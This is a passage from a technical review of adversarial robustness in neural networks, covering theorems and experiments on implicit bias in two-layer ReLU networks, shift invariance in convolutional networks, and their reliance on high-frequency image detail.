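then at every stationary point a single vector $z = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, with a suitable $\eta > 0$, fools the network on all its training examples. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example takes the score from $+1$ to $-1$ or below, and adding it to any negative example does the reverse. The length of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$.

The proof starts from the condition for a stationary point, which makes each hidden neuron's weight vector a combination of the training inputs:

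$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i.$$

Here $v_j$ is the neuron's output weight, no $\lambda_i$ is negative, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the neuron is active on example $i$ and 0 otherwise. A support vector machine's weights have nearly the same form. Because there are so few examples and they are nearly perpendicular, each gets a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and so acts as a support vector.

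Moving a positive example by $-z$ never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight, because $z$ points along the combination of examples that such a neuron responds to. It also raises the inputs to the neurons with negative output weights. Some of these inputs may start below the threshold of zero, so in the proof the first part of the perturbation brings them up to it. Every step after that lowers the score, and each of the many examples in $z$ contributes a little.

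In the worked example, $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)} = 4$. The constant at the end of the proof is $18\sqrt2$, or about 25, which gives a perturbation of length 102. That is longer than the input, so the general bound is useless here. It is loose because it allows for inputs that are not quite perpendicular. When they are exactly perpendicular ($p = 0$), the earlier steps of the proof give a length of about 9.5 to take the score from $+1$ to $-1$, and about 5 to bring it to zero. If each input has a single non-zero value, in a different position for each input, a perturbation of length 5 changes 2,500 values by 0.1 each.

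Comparing three networks that all give the 2,500 inputs scores of $+1$ or $-1$ shows why a margin problem would favour such a network. Vardi and colleagues compare the two that have one neuron per input. In the third, which has one neuron per class, each neuron's weights are the sum of all the inputs in its class, divided by $d$. The table assumes that each network's weights are divided between its layers to make its margin as large as possible.

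| Network | Parameter-space margin | Perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, offset $-1$ | 0.0002 | 50 |
| One neuron per input, no offset | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per class, no offset | 0.7 | 2 |

The first design is robust because its offsets keep the other 2,499 neurons safely off. But offsets count towards $\|\theta\|$, so the margin problem penalises them. Without offsets, every neuron is exactly at its threshold for the other inputs, and a small perturbation can switch on half of the neurons at once.

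The theorem holds for networks of any width and any starting weights, as long as the loss gets low enough. The harmful direction depends only on the training data, so it works against every network that gradient flow might reach. This matches how perturbations carry over between inputs and between models in practice.

The theorem's main weakness is its limit on the number of examples. Inner products between random inputs with 10,000 values are about 100, and the largest among a dozen such inputs is typically around 250, so the theorem covers only about a dozen of them. A version for larger datasets limits how many examples can have the smallest score, but nobody knows that number before training.

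Experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 values each, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 32,000 for the largest inputs. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ along one shared direction fooled the network on all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were also random, so these networks could only memorise. Both the theorem and the experiments concern training examples, and they leave open what happens when the data contain a pattern to learn.

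### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data drawn from $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a label and a centre vector of length $\sqrt d$, and its inputs are the centre plus random noise. The centres are nearly perpendicular. Whatever the network's width, gradient flow needs only about $k$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. Yet if each class has a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools this network on almost all new inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$.

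The reason is easiest to see in the linear classifier $w = \frac1d\sum_q y_q \mu_q$, where $\mu_q$ is the centre of cluster $q$. It classifies these data well, but its score changes when the input moves along any of the $k$ centres, and an attacker can use all of them together. Near a given input, the robust network's score responds to movement along only one centre. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, is also sensitive to all $k$ directions.

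They also point out that the nearest-neighbour rule would be more robust when the clusters are tight, since an attacker would have to move an input a distance of order $\sqrt d$. So neither the data nor the small number of examples makes the weakness unavoidable.

The conditions, like those of several earlier theorems, are hard to meet at ordinary input sizes. With the strongest noise allowed, even two clusters with perpendicular centres need inputs with about 1.4 million values. With noise a hundredth as strong, inputs with 10,000 values allow up to 26 clusters.

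Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent itself for a finite number of steps, starting from very small weights. In a similar setting with exactly perpendicular centres, they proved that every hidden neuron with a positive output weight comes to point towards the average of all the positive centres, and every other neuron towards the average of the negative ones. The result is close to a multiple of

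$$f(x) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{q\ \text{positive}} \mu_q^\top x\Bigr) - \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{q\ \text{negative}} \mu_q^\top x\Bigr),$$

which is the design with one neuron per class from the table. Its accuracy on new inputs is almost perfect, and falls to almost zero under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

If averaging is the cause, training with labels that keep the clusters apart should help, and Li and colleagues proved that it does. When a network is trained to identify each input's cluster, and only afterwards used to tell the two classes apart, each neuron learns one cluster centre and the network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because another network can identify every cluster correctly while each of its neurons also responds to the rest of its class, and that network is as easy to fool as the averaging one. The implicit bias of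 gradient descent therefore favours robustness in this case.

The theorem requires the number of input values to grow at least like $k^{10}$, which would be ten billion for ten clusters if the unspecified constant is 1. But the same averaging appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 input values. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, to separate five of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust at this task than networks trained on two, and the same was true for separating odd from even handwritten digits. The gain fits the theory, but finer labels are not enough to make networks robust, since a single gradient step fooled most of the ten-class networks in the earliest experiments.

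### Directions that training never changes

The networks described so far are easy to fool because of what they learn. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a different weakness, which comes from the parts of the weights that training leaves unchanged. Suppose that all the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, leaving $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs, so it has no component in the unused dimensions, and the weights keep their random starting values there.

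An attacker can exploit these leftovers. With standard starting weights, if $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are on for an input, the part of the input gradient that lies in the unused dimensions is very likely to have a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half of the neurons are on and half of the dimensions are unused, this is 0.35. For an input with a score of 1, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is then at most 2.8, while the input may have length $\sqrt d$. A perturbation in the unused dimensions also does not move the input closer to the other class, so its true label stays the same.

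Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving an input along one direction, the same for all inputs, changes the prediction, because a large gradient alone does not prove that an adversarial input exists. This theorem applies only when there are many more unused dimensions than neurons. For images of 784 pixels, it covers networks with at most three hidden neurons. The result about the gradient has no such limit.

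Real images only roughly fit the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 do. In the enlarged images described earlier, the differences between copied pixels are also unused dimensions.

Two simple remedies reduce the starting weights left over after training. One is to start with smaller weights. The other is to penalize the squared weights, which shrinks any part of them that training on the data does not maintain. If the penalty multiplies the weights by 0.9999 at each step, less than 1% of the leftovers remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network and digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks that could use all dimensions needed larger perturbations, but attacks confined to the 32 dimensions worked almost as well as before. Smaller starting weights therefore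 do not address averaged features, which lie within the data's own dimensions.

### Cases in which training finds a robust solution

Changing a network's design can change the effect of implicit bias. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. On clustered data, each neuron then tends to learn one cluster centre, and the trained network withstands any perturbation up to a constant size. When the centres have length 1, as in Min and Vidal's later work on the same question, no classifier can withstand perturbations of a larger order. This constant size corresponds to order $\sqrt d$ for the longer inputs above. On real datasets, shallow networks with such activations were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

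A small calculation suggests why an activation that raises its input to a power helps. Take $q$ perpendicular centres of length 1. A weight vector of length 1 that points at one centre has a product of 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest, for a total of 1. A weight vector of the same length that points at their average has a product of $1/\sqrt q$ with each, for a larger total of $\sqrt q$. If the activation cubes these products, the first total stays at 1 but the second falls to $1/\sqrt q$, so pointing at a single centre gives the larger total.

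Even with an ordinary ReLU, training sometimes aims at the right solution. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied what may be the smallest interesting case, with one training point at $-1$, another at $+1$ and the network

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ w_1x+b_1) - \max(0,\ w_2x+b_2).$$

Gradient flow approaches a network whose boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. Gradient descent with ordinary steps approaches the same network, but very slowly. Late in training, the boundary is at

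$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is nonzero for almost every choice of them. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. The boundary's distance from its best position therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$. If the offsets start at zero, the boundary starts at its best position, and training first moves it away.

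Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In about a tenth of those 2,368 runs, the constant in the numerator was 1 or more. The denominator must then reach about 100 for the boundary to come within 0.01 of the best one, which takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

They call this rate prohibitive, but its effect on robustness is mild. After something like 100,000 steps in such a run, the boundary is 0.1 away from its best position and already gives 90% of the best robust distance. The slow growth of the weights probably matters more for the leftover weights in unused dimensions. In the limit, the trained part of the weights would become so large that the leftovers no longer mattered, but the growth is logarithmic and ordinary training stops long before that. Lyu and Li sped up the growth by raising the step size as the loss fell. After 10,000 passes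 through MNIST, this gave a convolutional network a parameter-space margin of about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 for a fixed step size.

### The neural tangent kernel

In lazy training, a very wide network's weights hardly move, so its score is almost a linear function of them:

$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights. The gradient here is taken with respect to the weights, and it acts as a fixed list of features of $x$. Training such a model amounts to training a kernel machine with the kernel

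$$K(x,z) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; z),$$

the neural tangent kernel. This turns the question of how robust a wide network is into one about the kernel, as it was for the Gaussian kernel.

In a very wide two-layer ReLU network without offsets, where only the first layer learns, the derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's weights is proportional to the input $x$ if the neuron is on, and zero otherwise. The kernel for two inputs $x$ and $z$ is therefore $x^\top z$ times the share of neurons that are on for both, which is $(\pi-\theta_{xz})/2\pi$, where $\theta_{xz}$ is the angle between the inputs.

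Turning an input of length 1 by a small angle $\theta$ moves its features under this kernel by about $\sqrt{\theta/\pi}$, so dividing the angle by four only halves the movement. The ratio of feature movement to input movement therefore grows without limit as the perturbation shrinks, whereas with a Gaussian kernel it stays bounded.

A wide network can behave like a kernel machine without being as robust as a Gaussian one, because robustness depends heavily on the kernel. The tangent kernel between any two of the 2,500 perpendicular inputs is zero, so a machine using it gives them all equal weight. Ignoring the random starting score, a perturbation of about 4 along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ brings the score to zero. With a Gaussian kernel narrow enough to act like the nearest-neighbour rule, the boundary would be almost 71 away.

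The approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough. Under the logistic loss the weights grow without limit, so long training takes the network out of the lazy regime. Frei and colleagues stress that their theorem applies outside that regime, where the hidden neurons adapt to the data. Theorems therefore predict adversarial inputs both for two-layer networks whose neurons barely move and for those whose neurons learn cluster averages.

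### How far the two-layer results reach

Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep fully connected and convolutional networks, provided that scaling all the weights only rescales the score. The proofs that the resulting networks are easy to fool cover only two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks and other training methods as open questions. Vardi and colleagues' theorem also describes the end point of infinitely long training. To get near it, they raised the learning rate throughout training and continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which ordinary training never does. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing a finite number of steps, but they train only the first layer.

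Most of these theorems also need examples or clusters that are nearly perpendicular. Photographs generally aren't, because two that are bright in the same places have a large inner product unless the average brightness is subtracted first. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticise this restriction and propose instead that a network is fragile because it bases its decision on a small part of the available features, so an attacker has to change only that part.

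The simplest theorem considers $d$ random inputs in $d$ dimensions, each in its own class, and a linear network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perturbation whose size does not grow with $d$ can fool this network, while a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training input withstands perturbations of up to about $0.7\sqrt d$. Only one linear map produces the required outputs, so gradient descent could not have found a more robust linear network that also produces them. The weakness therefore comes from the linear architecture and the required outputs. In the two-layer ReLU results, by contrast, a robust network with the same architecture exists, but training does not find it.

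## A convolutional network that tells a white dot from a black dot

Gradient descent can fail to find a robust fully connected network, but a convolutional network can also be easy to fool because of its design. It applies the same filters at every position, and many such networks then average the results over the whole image, so moving an object hardly changes the scores. This shift invariance helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can also bring the decision boundary closer to the images.

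The main example has only two training images, one per class. Each is grey (value 0) except for a single dot, which is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. A fully connected network trained on the pair has a robust distance of nearly 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. For a shift-invariant convolutional network, the distance is only about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. The perturbation that fools the fully connected network erases the dot and leaves a grey image, whereas the one that fools the convolutional network is invisible.

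### Why only the average brightness is left

The explanation starts with a linear classifier that must give the same answer for every circular shift of an image. In a circular shift, pixels pushed off one edge return at the opposite edge. Let the classifier's weight vector $w$ have length 1. The proof has four steps.

1. Average the score over all $d$ shifts of an image. Each pixel value visits each position once, so the average is $\frac1d\left(\sum_i w_i\right)\left(\sum_i x_i\right)$. It depends on the total brightness of the image but not on how the pixels are arranged.
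2. If every shifted white dot scores higher than every shifted black dot, the gap between the two groups of scores can't exceed the difference between their averages.
3. That difference is largest when the weights have the largest possible sum. For a vector of length 1, this happens when every weight is $1/\sqrt d$ and the sum is $\sqrt d$.
4. With equal weights, all shifts of an image have the same score, so the gap reaches this limit.

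The widest possible gap is therefore the difference in total brightness divided by $\sqrt d$. The dot images have totals of 1 and −1, which gives $2/\sqrt d$. A linear classifier that doesn't have to ignore shifts can use the full distance between the two images, which is 2. For a 32-by-32 image, $\sqrt d$ is 32, so each image lies 1/32 from the boundary instead of 1. (Singla and colleagues call the whole gap the margin. As defined earlier, the margin is half of it.)

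An attacker can move the white-dot image to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/1024. That is an eighth of a brightness level in an ordinary image file, too small a change to store in the file. The attacker could also reach the boundary by darkening 128 of the 1,024 pixels by one level each.

With more images per class, the gap is the smallest difference in total brightness between images from opposite classes, again divided by $\sqrt d$. If some cats are brighter than some dogs and other cats are darker, no linear classifier can separate all their shifted copies. A network that classifies photographs must therefore use something other than average brightness, and the linear theorem alone doesn't show how robust it is.

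### Very wide networks

Singla and colleagues extended the result to infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks without offsets, using the neural tangent kernel. The two training images are $x$ and its exact negative $-x$, as the dots are. By symmetry, the score of a new image $z$ is then proportional to $k(z,x) - k(z,-x)$. When both layers of a fully connected network learn, the kernel is

$$k(z,x) = \frac1\pi\Bigl(2\,z^\top x\,(\pi-\phi) + \|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\phi\Bigr),$$

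where $\phi$ is the angle between the two images. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ reverses the sign of $z^\top x$ and turns $\phi$ into $\pi-\phi$. The sine terms cancel in the subtraction, and the difference is exactly $2\,z^\top x$. The boundary is therefore flat, and it is as far from the two images as possible.

The kernel of the convolutional network is the average of $k$ over all pairs of patches, one from each image. The same cancellation leaves a sum of products between patches. Because every pixel belongs to equally many patches, this sum is proportional to $\left(\sum_i z_i\right)\left(\sum_i x_i\right)$. The network's classification of $z$ therefore depends only on whether $z$ is brighter or darker than grey on average, and the white dot is again $1/\sqrt d$ from the boundary.

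The cancellation requires two images that are exact opposites, so the proof doesn't carry over to ordinary training sets. The networks that Singla and colleagues trained on the dots had finite width and didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but their robust distances still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

### How much of the loss comes from invariance?

Most of the loss of robustness in the dot example comes from combining invariance with a linear score. Suppose the score is instead the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values, which doesn't change when the image is shifted. The smallest perturbation that brings a white dot's score to zero darkens the dot to 0.5 and some other pixel to −0.5. Its length is 0.71 whatever the size of the image. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both classes, because a white dot and a shifted black dot are only 1.41 apart. A convolutional network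 could compute this score with two one-pixel filters if it kept each filter's largest response over all positions, but Singla and colleagues' networks average the responses.

The comparison also depends on whether shifted images are included. The linear classifier with a robust distance of 1 puts all its weight on the dot's original position. If the dot moves by one pixel, the classifier's score is 0 and the image lies exactly on the boundary. Chen and Zhu (2023) proved a general version of this in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*. They showed that a linear network with a built-in symmetry, such as shift invariance, always has a wider margin than a linear fully connected network trained on the same images, once the shifted or rotated copies are included. The symmetric network also has the same boundary as a fully connected network trained on all the copies,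 so adding shifted images to the linear classifier's training data would bring its boundary as close to the dots as the convolutional network's.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) argues that ordinary norms are the wrong measure for such tasks. If shifting an image never changes its true label, the distance between two images should ignore shifts. In effect, an attacker can then shift an image without adding to the measured size of the change. This changes the ranking for 32-by-32 dot images.

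| Score | Robust distance | Robust distance if shifts are free |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel at the dot's original position | 1 | 0 |
| Average brightness | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Brightest pixel plus darkest pixel | 0.71 | 0.71 |

### Digits, clothing and photographs

Singla and colleagues then tested whether shift invariance makes networks easier to fool on real images. They measured shift invariance by consistency, the share of cases where a network gives the same answer after a random shift. They trained fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The convolutional networks used for comparison had one convolutional layer, with circular padding so that filters wrapped around the image edges, and averaged that layer's output over all positions. Both kinds had similar accuracy on unchanged images. Under ten-step gradient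 attacks in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy, especially at large attack budgets.

A second MNIST experiment varied the invariance while keeping the same network design. Each network had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the whole image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Consistency was 18% without padding, 30% with 16 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. The more consistent networks lost accuracy faster under attack. This is the strongest evidence from real images, because the filters and the training stayed the same.

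The other comparisons were between existing designs. ResNets are deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and AlexNet is an older convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers instead of an average. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and have no built-in shift invariance.

| Images | Harder to fool (consistency) | Easier to fool (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
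| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected (16–21%) | Shift-invariant convolutional (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35%), sparse fully connected (29%) | Five ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | Two ResNets (87% and 88%) |

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on unchanged images but less accurate under attack.

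The pattern holds across these designs, but they differ in much more than shift invariance. AlexNet has fewer layers than a ResNet and is less accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. One of the transformers is only 3.7 percentage points less consistent than the nearest ResNet, which seems too little to explain a large difference in robustness. Other researchers had blamed adversarial inputs on batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network. Singla and colleagues ruled it out as an alternative explanation, because VGG networks without it were still easier to fool than AlexNet.

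The deep networks in these tests aren't fully shift-invariant either. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, so they keep only every second position in each direction. After five such layers, the design guarantees the same answer only if the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels and the padding is circular. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) notes that padding and image borders can also destroy the invariance, and that removing the strides can restore it. Much of a ResNet's consistency must therefore come from training.

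Shift invariance also can't be the only cause of adversarial inputs in convolutional networks. Daniely proved that if the activation function satisfies $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, a random first convolutional layer is enough to produce them, whatever the later layers compute and even if the network isn't shift invariant.

### Data on which invariance does no harm

To find out why invariance matters, Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets of vectors with 2,000 values each. In one, the vectors were random and perpendicular. Shifting just one random vector produces copies that point in 2,000 independent directions, so a shift-invariant network has to handle far more varied data than the training set contains. In the other dataset, the vectors were sine and cosine waves, with an odd number of cycles in one class and an even number in the other. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine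 and the cosine with the same number of cycles, so shifting adds no new directions. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations needed to fool each network.

| Data | Vectors per class | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

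On the waves, the convolutional network was two to three times as hard to fool as the fully connected one. Every complete wave averages to zero, so a linear shift-invariant classifier couldn't separate the two classes. The network must have learned a nonlinear rule, and its shift invariance didn't make it easier to fool.

Singla and colleagues used a third dataset to separate the effect of extra directions from the effect of a smaller margin. They gave all vectors in a class a shared component of size $p$, which keeps the classes apart however many vectors there are. With 200 vectors per class, the perturbation needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 at $p = 0$ to 0.170 at $p = 0.3$. With 50 vectors per class, it was similar at $p = 0.3$ (0.181). They tentatively conclude that invariance does harm when it shrinks the margin, and that extra directions matter mainly because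 they shrink it.

### Do robustness to shifts and robustness to small changes conflict?

Some later work suggests that robustness to small pixel changes conflicts with robustness to shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) had already proved this for a simple two-class task, in which one pixel is strong evidence for the class and every other pixel is weak evidence. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can reverse all the weak evidence, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong pixel. But shifting the image by up to three pixels in each direction can put that pixel in any of 49 places, hiding it among the others.

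Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, found a similar conflict in trained networks. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images. As they widened the range of rotations, the network's answers changed less under rotation but more when an attacker changed the pixels. The same happened with rotation-equivariant networks, whose internal features rotate along with the image.

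They also trained the network on attacked images, with and without rotations of up to 180 degrees, and tested it against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Training on attacked images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on rotated images | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | 44.9% | 33.1% | 80.1% |
| With rotations | 32.8% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary training with rotations first, then a gradual increase in rotation and attack strength | 37.2% | 63.0% | 66.6% |

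Adding rotations lowered accuracy by 12 points under attack but by 25 points on unchanged images, so the network may have had trouble learning a harder task. The gradual schedule improved all three figures, so part of the apparent conflict came from the training method.

Research on aliasing suggests the opposite. Aliasing occurs when a layer with a stride discards positions without first smoothing the signal, so fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. It is one reason convolutional networks are not fully shift-invariant. An attacker can also exploit it, because changes to the pixels the layer keeps can alter the output, while changes to the discarded ones help hide the attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, reduced aliasing throughout a ResNet-50 without training it on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under a 20-step attack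 with a budget of 2/255 per pixel rose from 11.7% to 61.7%. At 8/255 it was only 5.7%, and accuracy on unchanged images fell from 93.6% to 87.4%.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites earlier evidence that robust networks show less aliasing than ordinary ones. The ResNet-50 became harder to fool when it was modified to remove aliasing, a cause of lost shift invariance. This suggests that shift invariance isn't always harmful. But the modifications also blurred the signal and changed the ReLU, and blurring the input image alone raised accuracy at 2/255 to 29.7%, so the gain may have little to do with shifts.

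Built-in symmetry helps most clearly when the attack uses that symmetry. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable than regular ones to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), an ImageNet model with strict invariance to circular shifts was more robust than a version with the constraint relaxed when an attacker chose the worst shift. The advantage was much smaller for more realistic shifts, which crop the image or move it by a fraction of a pixel, because the invariance guarantee doesn't cover new pixels at the edges or interpolated values.

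Symmetry may also protect against small changes to pixels, but this is less clear. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does. A ten-layer network built entirely from equivariant layers, not trained on attacked images, kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The results were mixed on images already degraded by noise, blur or fog. With the same limit on pixel changes, a plain convolutional network kept 7.3% accuracy on these images. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch beside the ordinary first layer raised this to 13.6%, but putting the equivariant layer in front of the ordinary ones lowered it to 2.8%.

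Part of their theoretical case is that the input gradient has the same length for an image and all its rotated copies, but equal length doesn't make the gradient short. The average-brightness classifier has the same gradient for every shifted dot, yet each dot is 1/32 from the boundary.

*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) found a feature closely related to average brightness in a classifier designed for quantum computers. The classifier samples an image along concentric rings and ignores rotations. It can use the average brightness of each ring as well as patterns around and between the rings. Attacks made against ordinary networks transferred to it mainly through the ring averages, though how much the classifier used these averages varied between datasets. Suppressing them made the classifier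 substantially more robust to transferred attacks, and it still ignored rotations.

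## Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and their use of fine image detail

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that training leads a convolutional network to rely on fine detail because its filters are small and shared between positions, and that this is why the perturbations that fool these networks often look like fine-grained noise. Good experimental evidence supports this argument, but there is much weaker evidence that relying on fine detail makes the networks easy to fool.

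### Spatial frequency and small filters

Spatial frequency is the number of times a striped pattern goes from light to dark and back across an image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the frequency along a row ranges from 0, for uniform grey, to 16, for alternating black and white pixels. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of striped patterns and gives the strength of each. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine texture and the sharpness of edges.

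Sliding a filter across a striped pattern changes the strength of the stripes but not their frequency. A filter therefore multiplies each frequency by some factor. For a row filter with weights $(\frac14, \frac12, \frac14)$, which smooths the image, the factor at $u$ cycles is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{32}\right).$$

This factor is 1 at frequency 0, 0.5 at 8 and 0 at 16. The filter $(-\frac14, \frac12, -\frac14)$, which responds to sudden changes, does the opposite. No filter with three weights can pick out a narrow band of frequencies, because its factor is a polynomial of degree two in $e^{-2\pi i u/32}$ and so can be zero at no more than two of the 17 frequencies from 0 to 16. A filter with 32 weights can have the shape of a single wave and respond only to that wave's frequency. This trade-off between width in space and width in frequency is called the Fourier uncertainty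 principle.

### What training favours in linear networks

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks without activation functions, so the score is a linear function of the input however many layers they have. In its convolutional networks, every filter is as wide as the input and the last layer is fully connected. Both these networks and fully connected ones can represent any linear classifier, so any difference between the classifiers they learn comes from training.

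They proved that if training drives the loss to zero and the weights settle into a fixed direction, a fully connected network of any depth ends up as the hard-margin support vector machine. A convolutional network with $L$ layers instead approaches a stationary point of

$$\min_w\ \Bigl(\sum_u |\hat w_u|^{2/L}\Bigr)^{L/2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

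where $\hat w_u$ is the strength of frequency $u$ in the classifier's weights.

Each layer multiplies a frequency by its own factor, so $\hat w_u$ is a product of $L$ numbers. Producing a strength of $c$ requires squared weights that add up to at least $L c^{2/L}$. For example, one classifier might use one frequency with strength 1, and another might use four frequencies with strength 0.5 each. Both have weight vectors of length 1, so a fully connected network needs the same minimum sum of squared weights for either. In a two-layer convolutional network, the second classifier needs twice the minimum sum of the first, and in a four-layer one it needs 2.8 times as much. Training a convolutional network therefore favours classifiers that use few frequencies, and this preference grows stronger with depth.

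The fully connected network has the widest possible $\ell_2$ margin, so the convolutional network's margin can't be wider. A two-layer convolutional network instead maximises the margin in a norm that measures a perturbation by its single strongest frequency. The theorem doesn't determine whether the favoured frequencies are high or low, and Gunasekar and colleagues leave the case of small filters open.

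### A signal hidden in the images

Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four network designs on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with full-width filters, convolutional with small filters, and locally connected, which has small filters with different weights at each position. To find out which frequencies each design learns, they created a random pattern for each class within a narrow band of frequencies and added it to all training and test images of that class. A network that learned to detect these patterns could classify every image correctly. They made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one because photographs have so little high-frequency content.

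The table shows test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Most of the figures without a signal come from *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study.

| Network | No signal | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
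| Small filters, not shared | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width shared filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Networks with small filters but no weight sharing gained some accuracy from the high-frequency signal, while those with weight sharing but no small filters gained almost none. Only networks with both used nearly all of the signal. Depth also mattered, since a network with both features but one hidden layer reached only 53.6%.

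One possible reason is that a full-width filter has a separate factor for each frequency, so a very weak signal has little influence on the factor for its own frequency. In a small filter, a few weights set the factors for all frequencies together, so a filter that learns to sharpen edges also amplifies the hidden pattern. A stack of three such layers amplifies it at each layer.

A second experiment included networks with ReLUs and spread the signal over a random tenth of all frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% with small shared filters and from 52.4% to 87.2% with full-width filters, but only from 48.5% to 54.9% in the fully connected network. This suggests that the preference for a few frequencies isn't limited to linear networks.

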